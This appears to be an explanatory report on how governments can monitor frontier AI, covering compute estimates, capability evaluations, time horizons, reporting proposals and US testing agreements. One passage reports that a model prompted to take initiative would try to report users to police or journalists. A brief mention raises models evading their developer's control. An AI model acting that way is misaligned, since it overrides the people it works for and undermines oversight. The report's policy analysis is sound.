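# Government situational awareness of frontier AI: how public bodies can track advanced capabilities they do not build

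## Why governments depend on companies for knowledge of frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. It can write software, answer questions about virology and work through a long task on a computer with little supervision. A few private companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Governments buy access to the models, and some pass laws about them, but they do not build them. Officials who want to know what these models can do therefore have to ask the companies, test what the companies let them test, or infer it from evidence available outside the companies.

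Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 and universities produced one, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). OpenpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier", as the research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advance, citations or historical interest. The companies also publish less than they used to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models.

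Governments learned about nuclear weapons and the early internet in a different way. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos developed the bomb, and the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* then gave the American state's knowledge of the field a legal basis. The Act provided for federally conducted research, government control of fissionable material, and an administration that would keep Congress "currently informed" so that it could legislate further.

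The internet began as a defence project. In DARPA's *ARPANET* (2025), the US defence research agency recounts how it hired the firm BBN in 1968 to build the first routers and paid for the Stanford work on the protocols that computers still use to exchange data. Commercial email could not travel over the government's backbone until officials gave one company permission in 1988. For two decades, then, the state was the paymaster, and for most of that time it also decided who could use the network. It had little need to ask what the technology could do, because its own staff and contractors were building it. (It still did not foresee what the internet would become, which is a separate kind of knowledge.)

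Governments lack the knowledge of frontier AI that would come with owning it. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Janet Egan, Spencer Michaels and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands". According to the report, the United States houses about 74% of the world's computing power, and private companies own almost 94% of that share. But companies do not know what is in the government's classified files on weapons design. Anthropic has therefore worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American warheads, to assess its models for nuclear risks, which neither could do alone.

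### What situational awareness means

The phrase "situational awareness" comes from aviation. By the early 1990s people were using it so freely that researchers had begun to argue over whether it meant anything. In *An Introduction to the Concept of Situation Awareness*, Pew called it the buzzword of the decade and settled on the definition that human-factors researcher Mica Endsley had given in 1988. Endsley's chapter in the same volume divides awareness into three levels, each building on the one before.

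- **Perceiving.** A pilot sees three aircraft and notes their position and speed. In AI, a government tester records that a new model has broken into a simulated company network without human help.
- **Understanding.** The pilot grasps from the aircraft's formation and location what they are probably there to do. An analyst works out what the test result means: whether a criminal gang of modest skill could now do what used to take a team of specialists, given the defences that real companies have.
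- **Projecting.** The pilot predicts the attack in time to choose a response. The government expects that a model anyone can download will have the same skill before long, and warns hospitals and power companies to repair their systems first. Egan and colleagues think this particular projection a safe one, since capabilities that appear at the frontier have reliably turned up soon afterwards in cheaper, foreign or openly available models.

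Endsley observed that a novice may match an expert at perceiving information, the first level of situational awareness, but fall far short at understanding it, the second. For example, a novice can read an AI model's test score without understanding what it implies about the model's capabilities.

The crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down a commercial airliner because they took it for a hostile aircraft. Their procedure for hostile aircraft was to warn and then fire, and Endsley attributes the mistake to their picture of the situation rather than to the decision they based on it. A well-drafted AI law can fail in the same way if its drafters are mistaken about what the models do. Endsley adds that a team is aware only when each member knows what his or her own job requires, so even excellent knowledge at a testing institute does little good if the health ministry never hears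 of it. Pew distinguishes the awareness that experts would want, given time to reflect, from the part of it that a crew could actually obtain. For a government, the obtainable part depends heavily on what companies are willing to show.

Egan and colleagues apply the idea to government, defining situational awareness as the ability to "detect, analyze, and understand emerging AI capabilities, risks, and opportunities". This means knowing what frontier AI systems can do now, what that implies and what is likely to come next, early enough to act. They say it takes both a flow of information from developers and people in government who can interpret it. Situational awareness is the first of three capacities they want the state to have. The second is policy agility, the ability to change rules quickly when the facts change, and the third is incident response, the ability to contain the damage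 when something goes wrong. Each capacity improves the others. An incident, for example, shows officials something about AI that they had missed.

All of this is monitoring rather than regulation. A monitoring body gathers and reports information, while a regulator can forbid, fine or license. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a monitoring body. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. Monitoring can come close to regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal that would require the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI at the time, CAISSI since autumn 2026),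 to evaluate models before release. The information would be compulsory, but the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline.

Using AI inside government is different again. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office exists to speed up adoption, which gives it reasons to judge the products favorably. But it needs much of the same knowledge, because nobody should rely on a model in battle without knowing where it fails.

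### Compute, evaluations, safeguards and internal use

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Outsiders can estimate it in two main ways. The first multiplies the number of chips by the training time and the speed each chip achieves. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip averages 40% of its maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The second uses the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of a word) of text, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

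The second method requires the figures that leading companies have stopped publishing. According to Stanford HAI, when neither method works, Epoch AI compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

Governments care about the amount of compute because more compute has generally meant more capability, and because a giant cluster of chips is hard to hide. But compute is only a rough guide to capability. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of data.

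A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can troubleshoot advanced laboratory work on viruses. Most expert virologists surveyed predicted that no model would surpass a top team until after 2030. Egan and colleagues report that by 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of the experts and matched the best. Scores on such tests depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, so a low score can result from either a weak model or inadequate testing.

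Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters and checks on account holders, that stop a model from being used for harm. They leave the underlying capability in place, so a government wants to know both what the model can do without them and how easily someone could get past them. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it sells the model. Customers don't see this use, and neither do officials who rely only on the companies' published products.

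### The proposal of 2021

Much of the present thinking goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), which predates ChatGPT. Its starting point was that facial recognition, deepfakes and biased software had all spread before governments understood them, although the underlying techniques had been in open research for more than a decade. Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, thought governments relied too much on calling in experts after something had already happened. A finance ministry, by contrast, tracks inflation through a statistical series.

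"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" distinguishes measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes. It proposes that governments test AI systems already in use for bias, unreliability and potential for misuse. The US standards agency NIST did similar testing in 2019, when it examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found marked differences in accuracy between demographic groups. The paper also proposes that governments track AI research through benchmark scores, numbers of papers, and the computing power, data and money going in. A spike in work on AI for cyberattack, for example, might prompt a government to spend more on cyber defence.

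They expected this to provide early warning and other benefits. Officials could check whether products obeyed the law, publish rankings that would push companies to compete on fairness, and direct research money better. The state would also gain staff who understood the technology. For that reason, they wanted government to set the objectives and keep the core data, even if it contracted out some of the work. They feared that the measurement body would have no connection to anyone making decisions.

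In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access for governments, which would examine what an ordinary customer could buy and would not seek a company's internal information. This limit mattered little in 2021, when so much research was public, but a monitor held to it today would miss internal deployment altogether and see each new model only when the public did. Their predictions have held up better. They warned that if governments did nothing, the information gap between state and industry would widen, and the fall in disclosure is consistent with that. They also expected private interests to supply the missing measurements in ways that suited those interests. The outcome has been milder, but the standard public counts of models and computing power do come from Epoch AI, a research group, rather than a statistics office.

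In late 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States each founded an AI safety institute, the forerunners of UK AISI and CAISI, and Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report to the US government. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that twelve companies had done so by late 2025. California passed a transparency law for frontier developers in September 2025. In 2026, Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking, and Executive Order 14409 sought early access for the government by agreement.

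### Information before rules

Egan and colleagues describe a dilemma that explains why governments need information before they write rules. Rules written early rest on projections that may be wrong, but waiting for complete evidence may leave people exposed to a threat that moves faster than legislation. Their example of the first danger is the open letter of early 2023, in which more than a thousand signatories asked for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. They think the pause would have deprived the country of transformative breakthroughs, but that judgment relies on hindsight, and the absence of a disaster does not show that the worry was foolish. Their better example is nuclear power. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet after it and Chernobyl the United States approved no new reactors for more than thirty years. Without a trusted source on how bad an accident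 was, the public will tend to assume the worst.

Information about frontier AI helps governments whether or not a dangerous capability is coming. If one is, early notice gives them time for work that is slow and mostly lies outside AI, such as strengthening the defences of power grids and improving protection against biological attack. If nothing much is coming, officials can leave the companies alone and explain why. A rule, by contrast, does harm or does nothing if it is aimed at the wrong thing. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says that effective governance requires visibility into how frontier capabilities are evolving, even though OpenAI is one of the companies that would come under scrutiny.

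Critics object first to the burden on companies. In a 2024 survey that Egan and colleagues cite, more than half of European technology stakeholders said that the EU's data protection law and its AI Act had made it harder to start and expand companies. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, from the think tank Third Way, warns that government will learn more slowly if oversight turns into a "punitive dragnet". But the European complaint is about broad rules that burden small firms most, and a duty to inform the government can be limited to the few companies that train frontier models.

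A harder problem is that voluntary disclosure puts candid companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. The company drew criticism, though later tests showed that several competitors' models sometimes did the same. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks, for fear of liability. Governments therefore have reason to ask every developer the same questions, and to be careful about punishing companies for their answers.

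Others fear, with some reason, that monitoring leads to control. Whittlestone and Clark said that better information would let governments exert more influence over the industry. Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, reported that the US government had already begun to influence the release of frontier models, and that technology companies and policy groups were uneasy about how opaquely it did so. A law can restrict who may see the information collected and what they may do with it, and the proposal for an evaluator without a veto is an attempt at this. But such limits hold only as long as the government respects them. The best reply is that governments also intervene without good information, and are then likely to do it clumsily.

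The last complaint, from the opposite side, is that people say "we need more evidence" when they would rather not act. Measurement of AI will probably never feel complete. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) says that capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure and manage them, so a government that waits for certainty could wait indefinitely. Egan and colleagues concede this, calling a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many risks, and they want contingency plans drawn up beforehand. Governments can model such plans on the companies' own safety policies. Those that METR first studied, in 2024, all used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that a developer decides in advance will call for stronger precautions. A government can likewise decide, before the test results arrive, which result would make it act and what it would then do. Without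 such a commitment, the critics are right, and monitoring can go on for years in place of a decision.

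## Deciding what a government needs to know

A government that intends to act on a test result has to know which result would lead it to act. The simplest way to work this out is to start from the decision. Officials name an action they might take, such as telling hospitals to disconnect old equipment, and ask what would have to be true about AI to justify it. They then identify what evidence would indicate that this is true, who has that evidence, and how late it can arrive and still be useful.

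That last step depends on the response as much as on the technology. Suppose a frontier model can break into a common hospital system, and a model that anyone can download will match it 120 days later. If hospitals need 90 days to replace the system, officials have 30 days to hear of the result, check it and send a warning. If they send it on day 60, hospitals will be exposed for a month, however accurate the warning is.

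For five decisions that a government might face, the method gives roughly these answers:

| Decision | Question | Indicator | Who holds it | How fresh it must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch critical systems | Can a model break into software that power and water companies run? | Cyber tests with safeguards off; lists of flaws the model has found | Developer, government testers, cyber agency | Before release, then within days of each new finding |
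| Warn hospitals | Are attackers using AI against hospitals, or about to? | Attack reports; accounts closed for misuse; skill of downloadable models | Hospitals, police, developers, cloud companies | Hours for an attack under way, weeks for a likely one |
| Tighten biosecurity | How much does a model help a novice beyond what books and search engines offer? | Trials comparing people with and without the model | Developer, outside evaluators, government biologists | Well before the capability arrives, because laboratory rules change slowly |
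| Restrict a release | Can users or thieves get past the protections on a dangerous model? | Attempts to defeat safeguards; audits of security; capability tests | Developer, outside testers | Must concern the exact version up for release |
| Open talks with another state | How close are its developers to the capability in question? | Tests of foreign models; estimates of chips and data centres | Intelligence agencies, research groups, the other state | Every quarter, and after any surprising release |

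No single company could fill in this table. A developer knows the most about its own release, but hospitals and the police see attacks first, and an American developer may know little about a Chinese developer's release. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends tracking other countries' progress for this reason, alongside mandatory reporting at home.

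The wording of the question matters too. For biosecurity, the question is how much a model adds to the danger, which a test score alone cannot show. A model may answer every question in a virology exam and still add little if a determined student could find the same answers in a library.

### What each kind of information reveals

Most officials want to know what a model can do, and capability evaluations come closest to answering that. But it is hard to infer consequences from a score. A system can score well because its training data included the test questions, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a British study of government monitoring. According to *The Closing Window*, benchmarks also miss important capabilities, so it is hard to translate a result into a level of risk and harder still to set a clear red line. A high score also may not mean that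 a model does good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

Reports on safeguards show how much effort testers needed to get past a developer's protections. They are informative as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, but anyone who steals the weights (the model's trained parameters) can run the model without the filters and account checks, and can retrain it to stop refusing. A government therefore also needs to know how secure the weights are. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers report, among other things, their encryption, their physical access controls, and a full account of every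 breach or leak, though developers can report only the thefts they have noticed.

Compute figures are available earliest, because a company has to plan and budget for its chips before it trains a model. Officials can use these figures to judge the scale of upcoming training runs and how fast they are growing, but the figures give only a rough idea of what a model will be able to do. If a developer refuses to answer questions, officials can still learn some of what they need from its chips and data centres.

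A developer's own use of its models is much harder to see from outside. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safety measures are in place and who oversees them. Officials would then learn about the strongest systems before any customer did, and get some idea of how much AI research those systems do. But even an evaluator with unusual access may be unable to share what it saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely published their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so an official who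 saw all of it might still have been unsure what to conclude.

Developers also make forecasts. A company knows what it plans to train next, and its staff have watched earlier versions improve, so its forecast of next year's model is useful. But it may be tempted to tell investors and regulators different things, to impress the former and reassure the latter. One remedy is to ask for forecasts that can be checked later, such as the probability that the company's next model will pass a named cyber test by June. Officials can then compare these forecasts with the results, although each company will make so few that it will take years to judge its accuracy.

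Incident reports cover what went wrong outside the laboratory, including failures that testers did not think to look for. They come late, and they leave out harms that nobody traced to AI. Kolt and colleagues noted that the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. It omitted near misses, in which luck or a quick response prevented harm.

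### Monitoring usage after release

A count of incidents is hard to interpret without a count of uses. Thirty errors in a month are alarming if hospitals consulted the model a thousand times, but much less so if they consulted it ten million times. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should link data on incidents to data on use, much as the US drug regulator links effects across the population to what individual doctors observe.

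Several companies may hold data on how a model is used. OpenAI develops and runs the models behind ChatGPT and owns the application, so it has all the usage data for it. When someone practises a language with Duolingo Max, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4, Duolingo and the company running the model both process the conversation, but Duolingo and its users may expect that company to keep it private. The company running a model can also be different from its developer. Microsoft, for example, has run the French developer Mistral's Mistral Large model for customers. A government that questioned only developers would miss much of the data, and nobody can count the uses of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

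Stein and colleagues list figures that a government could request first, along with the drawbacks of each:

- The volume of use in each industry could show that a critical sector has come to depend on one model. Companies may object that the same figures would show competitors where the unmet demand is.
- The purpose of requests, such as screening job applications or giving medical advice, would help regulators decide where to look first. If many employers screen applicants with the same few systems, for instance, one bias could shut the same people out everywhere.
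- The number of refused requests and closed accounts measures misuse, but a company that must report misuse has a reason to detect less of it. Attackers could also learn from the details.
- Anonymised conversations, which users agree to share, are the richest source. People who know that someone may read their conversations behave differently, though, and privacy remains a serious concern.

Governments already collect comparable data. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated figures from payment companies, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets it require businesses to answer its surveys. The US Census Bureau asks firms directly whether they use AI. These methods suit gradual trends, such as which jobs are changing or which regions are falling behind. They are of little help in catching a rare and dangerous user, whose requests are lost in a total of billions.

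### The reporting plans of 2023 and 2024

Two early proposals set out routines for meeting such wishes. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, was written in mid-2023, just after three leading developers had promised the British government early access to their models. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published it as their own view. Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that access alone would give enough foresight, and suggested a voluntary pilot in which companies would send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a British government unit.

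Each report would have two parts. One would describe every evaluation of the model, with its results, who carried it out and what precautions they took. The other would give the compute used, the training time, the number and type of chips, and where the chips were and who supplied them. Companies would send increasingly full reports as work progressed, ideally the first a month before training and another at least a month before release. Mulani and Whittlestone thought officials would learn things from the reports that they could not learn by trying out the model, such as the results of tests that the government lacked the skill to run. The unit would advise standards bodies, regulators, and the government's security and scientific advisers.

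The 2024 proposal by Kolt and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind, universities and think tanks, is broader and sorts the information by who should receive it.

- **Development and deployment** covers training methods, data, compute, upcoming training runs, and current and expected uses. Only government would receive this, because competitors could exploit it.
- **Risks and harms** covers safety test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive it.
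- **Mitigations** covers safeguards, security standards, staff screening and the occasions when these failed. The same three groups would receive it.

A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. In the paper's cybersecurity example, the locations of data centres go to government alone, while evidence that a model can find and exploit software flaws goes to all three groups. Some information is harder to classify. For example, a new method of training a model to behave safely is a precaution that others should copy, but it may also make the model more useful and so be a trade secret.

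Kolt and colleagues foresaw most of what could go wrong. Companies might misreport, by accident or on purpose, or test less so they have less to disclose. Officials might fail to protect or understand the information they received. The paper says any government recipient should have good information security, technical competence, the authority to respond, and independence, and acknowledges that governments would need time to develop this combination.

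The plans are good guides to what information exists and who should see it, but weaker on when companies should report it. Kolt and colleagues left open whether companies should report on fixed dates or when a model crosses a capability threshold. Neither plan has a separate category for a developer's own use of its models, and both cover what companies could supply in more detail than what officials would do with it.

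### How quickly a measurement goes out of date

A government can roughly estimate the timing from how fast models improve. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

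When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has continued since, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or nearly twice as fast as in the earlier period. The growth after *t* months is then

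growth = 2^(*t* / 3.6)

The horizon grows by a factor of about 1.2 in 30 days (2^0.27), 1.8 in a quarter (2^0.83) and 10 in a year (2^3.33). With a doubling time of seven months, it would grow by a factor of only 3.3 in a year. At the faster rate, a government that relies on an annual survey could be working from a figure ten times too low by the time the next edition appears. The month's notice in the British plan looks reasonable by comparison, as does the minimum of a week or two that METR needs to test a model.

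The speed of the trend is more certain than the figure for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. (If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 10% change either way would put a year's growth at between 8 and 13 times.) The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the ordinary difference in speed between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at that rate. The evidence is weakest for long tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the set it introduced in January, and used estimates for the rest. Officials can therefore trust a comparison between two models more than the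 number of hours for either.

A longer time horizon also does not necessarily mean more danger. The tasks are mainly software work, and tidying up a company's code is harmless even if it would take a person a week, whereas a dangerous answer about a pathogen might take an expert ten minutes to write. METR found that time horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, so a model's horizon in software cannot be used as a measure of its horizon in biology.

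The number of hours a task takes is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This counts more against extrapolating from benchmarks to real work than against METR's direct measurements,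 but a minister shown a steep curve is likely to make that extrapolation.

The 50% success rate should not reassure a government either, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. In practice, the chances are not independent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help an attacker only with the tasks that had mixed results. How much harm follows depends on who can use the model, what its safeguards stop, and whether the target has repaired its systems, none of which the horizon measures.

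### Broad collection or a short list

There is a reasonable case for collecting many kinds of information. Nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, left out general-purpose models because the drafters had not foreseen them. Some information also cannot be collected later. An agency that starts counting AI use in hospitals only after an accident will have no earlier figures for comparison. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore listed a wide range of things a government might measure, from energy use to the loss of skills among users.

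Someone in government has to read all the information it collects. Mulani and Whittlestone imagined a team of three, with one policy manager and two subject experts. If six developers each trained five models a year and reported four times on each, the team would receive 120 reports. Each expert would have to read more than one a week, in addition to questioning results and talking to ministries. An important finding in an unread report does no good, and may do harm, since the company can truthfully say that it told the government. Stored information can also leak. Companies that receive the same request from several offices may put less care into each answer, which is one reason the British plan had them report to a single body.

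A short list is the better starting point for a small team, and officials can drop any question whose answer would not change their decisions. Stein and colleagues recommend building up from there by requesting one figure, analysing it, judging whether it was useful, and using the result to choose the next request. The Ada Lovelace Institute's own list is long, but it also advised the British government to begin at once with small pilot projects, such as asking developers to notify the government when they start a large training run.

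The questions also have to be exact. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on making a government-led AI project safe, recommends naming the precise capabilities that developers must report and the tests that detect them, and leaving a wide gap between the level that triggers a report and the level that triggers a pause. The growth formula gives a rough size for that gap. Suppose a government would restrict a model once its time horizon on some set of cyberattack tasks reached 40 hours, and needs three months to prepare. If that horizon also grows by a factor of 1.8 each quarter, developers should report at about 22 hours. If the government needs six months, they should report at under 13.

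A short list of questions reflects what officials already worry about, so a developer could answer every one honestly while something nobody asked about went wrong. An easy safeguard is to end each report with an open question about what surprised the company's staff. Governments can also keep some basic figures, such as compute and volume of use, in the same format every year, even when no decision depends on them yet. These figures take little time to read, and analysts can go back to them when a new question comes up.

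## Obtaining information by voluntary agreement

The quickest way for a government to get information from a developer is to ask for it. A voluntary agreement requires no legislation, and the two sides can revise the terms as the models change. In the United States, they usually sign a memorandum of understanding, which states what each side intends to do. Either side can normally withdraw. The developer lets government staff test its models, and in return it gets testers who know things about weapons and hacking that its own staff do not.

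### What an access agreement has to settle

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and plans to sell it in May. How much the government knows about the model by then depends on the terms of its agreement with the developer.

The agreement has to identify the models it covers. If it covers only new products, the developer doesn't have to share information about a model that only its own engineers use, or about an update that makes an old product much better at hacking. The agreement also has to specify when testers get access. Early access gives them weeks to work, but the developer may keep training the model, and the results may not hold for the version it sells. If testers receive the final version only a few days before release, they may not finish.

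Governments and developers also negotiate whether to reduce or remove a model's safeguards for testing. When a model refuses to write an attack on a piece of software, a tester cannot tell whether it is unable to or has only learned to refuse. Developers therefore frequently give the US testing centre, known as CAISI until autumn 2026, versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

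The centre convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies, through which evaluators from across government can take part in the tests and give feedback. Results must reach people outside the centre to be of much use, but each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. If testers draw on classified information about weapons, their findings may be classified too, and the developer's engineers might not be allowed to read about the problem they are supposed to fix.

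Publication is the most delicate part of these agreements. A developer will reasonably want to check a report for trade secrets and for instructions that a criminal could use. If it can also block publication, the public will mostly see flattering reports. NIST gave no publication terms in its announcement, but disclosed that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. One evaluation that the centre published, in September 2025, compared American models with the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and test without an agreement.

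### The US agreements from 2024 to 2026

MeriTalk recounts that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Both agreements let the institute test models before public release. A year later the two companies published accounts of the work, which Egan and colleagues summarise. The American and British institutes had found weaknesses in the companies' defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and Anthropic also credited them with improving its security and monitoring. Free expert help of this kind gives a company a self-interested reason to keep cooperating.

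Other developers took part less visibly. xAI signed a memorandum during the Biden administration, and Google's published principles mention working with governments. But neither company's report on its latest model in 2025 mentioned sharing information with the government, and Egan and colleagues could not establish how much either had shared. Google had also promised at the Seoul summit to report publicly what its models could do and how outsiders, including governments, helped assess the risks. After releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took three weeks to publish a brief summary and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. Critics of the delay included sixty British parliamentarians. A government that wants a report before release therefore has to write that deadline into the agreement.

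On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that those partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. All five companies had now agreed to testing before release and further study afterwards. The commerce secretary had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government.

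Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described this as a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized rapid innovation. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering an executive order on AI and cybersecurity and some form of pre-release clearance for new models. The companies had therefore volunteered while officials were openly discussing stronger measures.

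### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order four weeks later, on 2 June. Its full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mostly with defending computer systems. Section 3 deals with access to models. It gave the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a process, and they had only to consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI sat. The process works as follows:

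1. Officials develop classified benchmarks, meaning secret tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model has reached the threshold. The director first consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development.
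3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such help.
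5. A final clause rules out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model.

Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training a model on the questions. But it also means that outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible, and a developer may learn only from the NSA how close its model is to the threshold.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although journalists often describe them as a period before its general release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the government could start testing on 2 August, 60 days before the public launch. But 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a developer that handed over its model for one afternoon would be within the order's wording, although METR needs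 at least a week or two to test a model.

The ban on licensing limits only what officials can do under section 3 and leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. The order also ends with the usual declaration that it creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the ban.

Because the threshold concerns only hacking, a model could give expert help with a dangerous virus, or with chemical or nuclear weapons, and never become a covered model. The same is true of a model that speeds up AI research or evades its developer's control. The order also excludes models that a company keeps for its own engineers, because the 30 days count back from a planned release, and it does not request figures on compute, usage or misuse. Hacking was the obvious place to start in a year when Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners.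 The testing agreements with CAISI cover some of what the order omits, since they apply to national security risks in general. The government therefore has two voluntary channels with different lead agencies, and a finding about biology has to come through the CAISI agreements, which the order barely mentions.

### The unpublished framework

The administration met its 60-day deadline of 1 August, according to Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that two days later a White House official confirmed to reporters that the framework was final and that industry partners would come in to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents. Officials previewed the framework to a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

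On 9 September more than 25 organisations asked the president to publish the White House AI framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They included groups that seldom agree, among them Public Citizen, the Center for American Progress, the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might keep some parts confidential for national security, but wanted the standards, requirements and working procedure made public. They argued that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress could not legislate sensibly without knowing what the executive was already doing.

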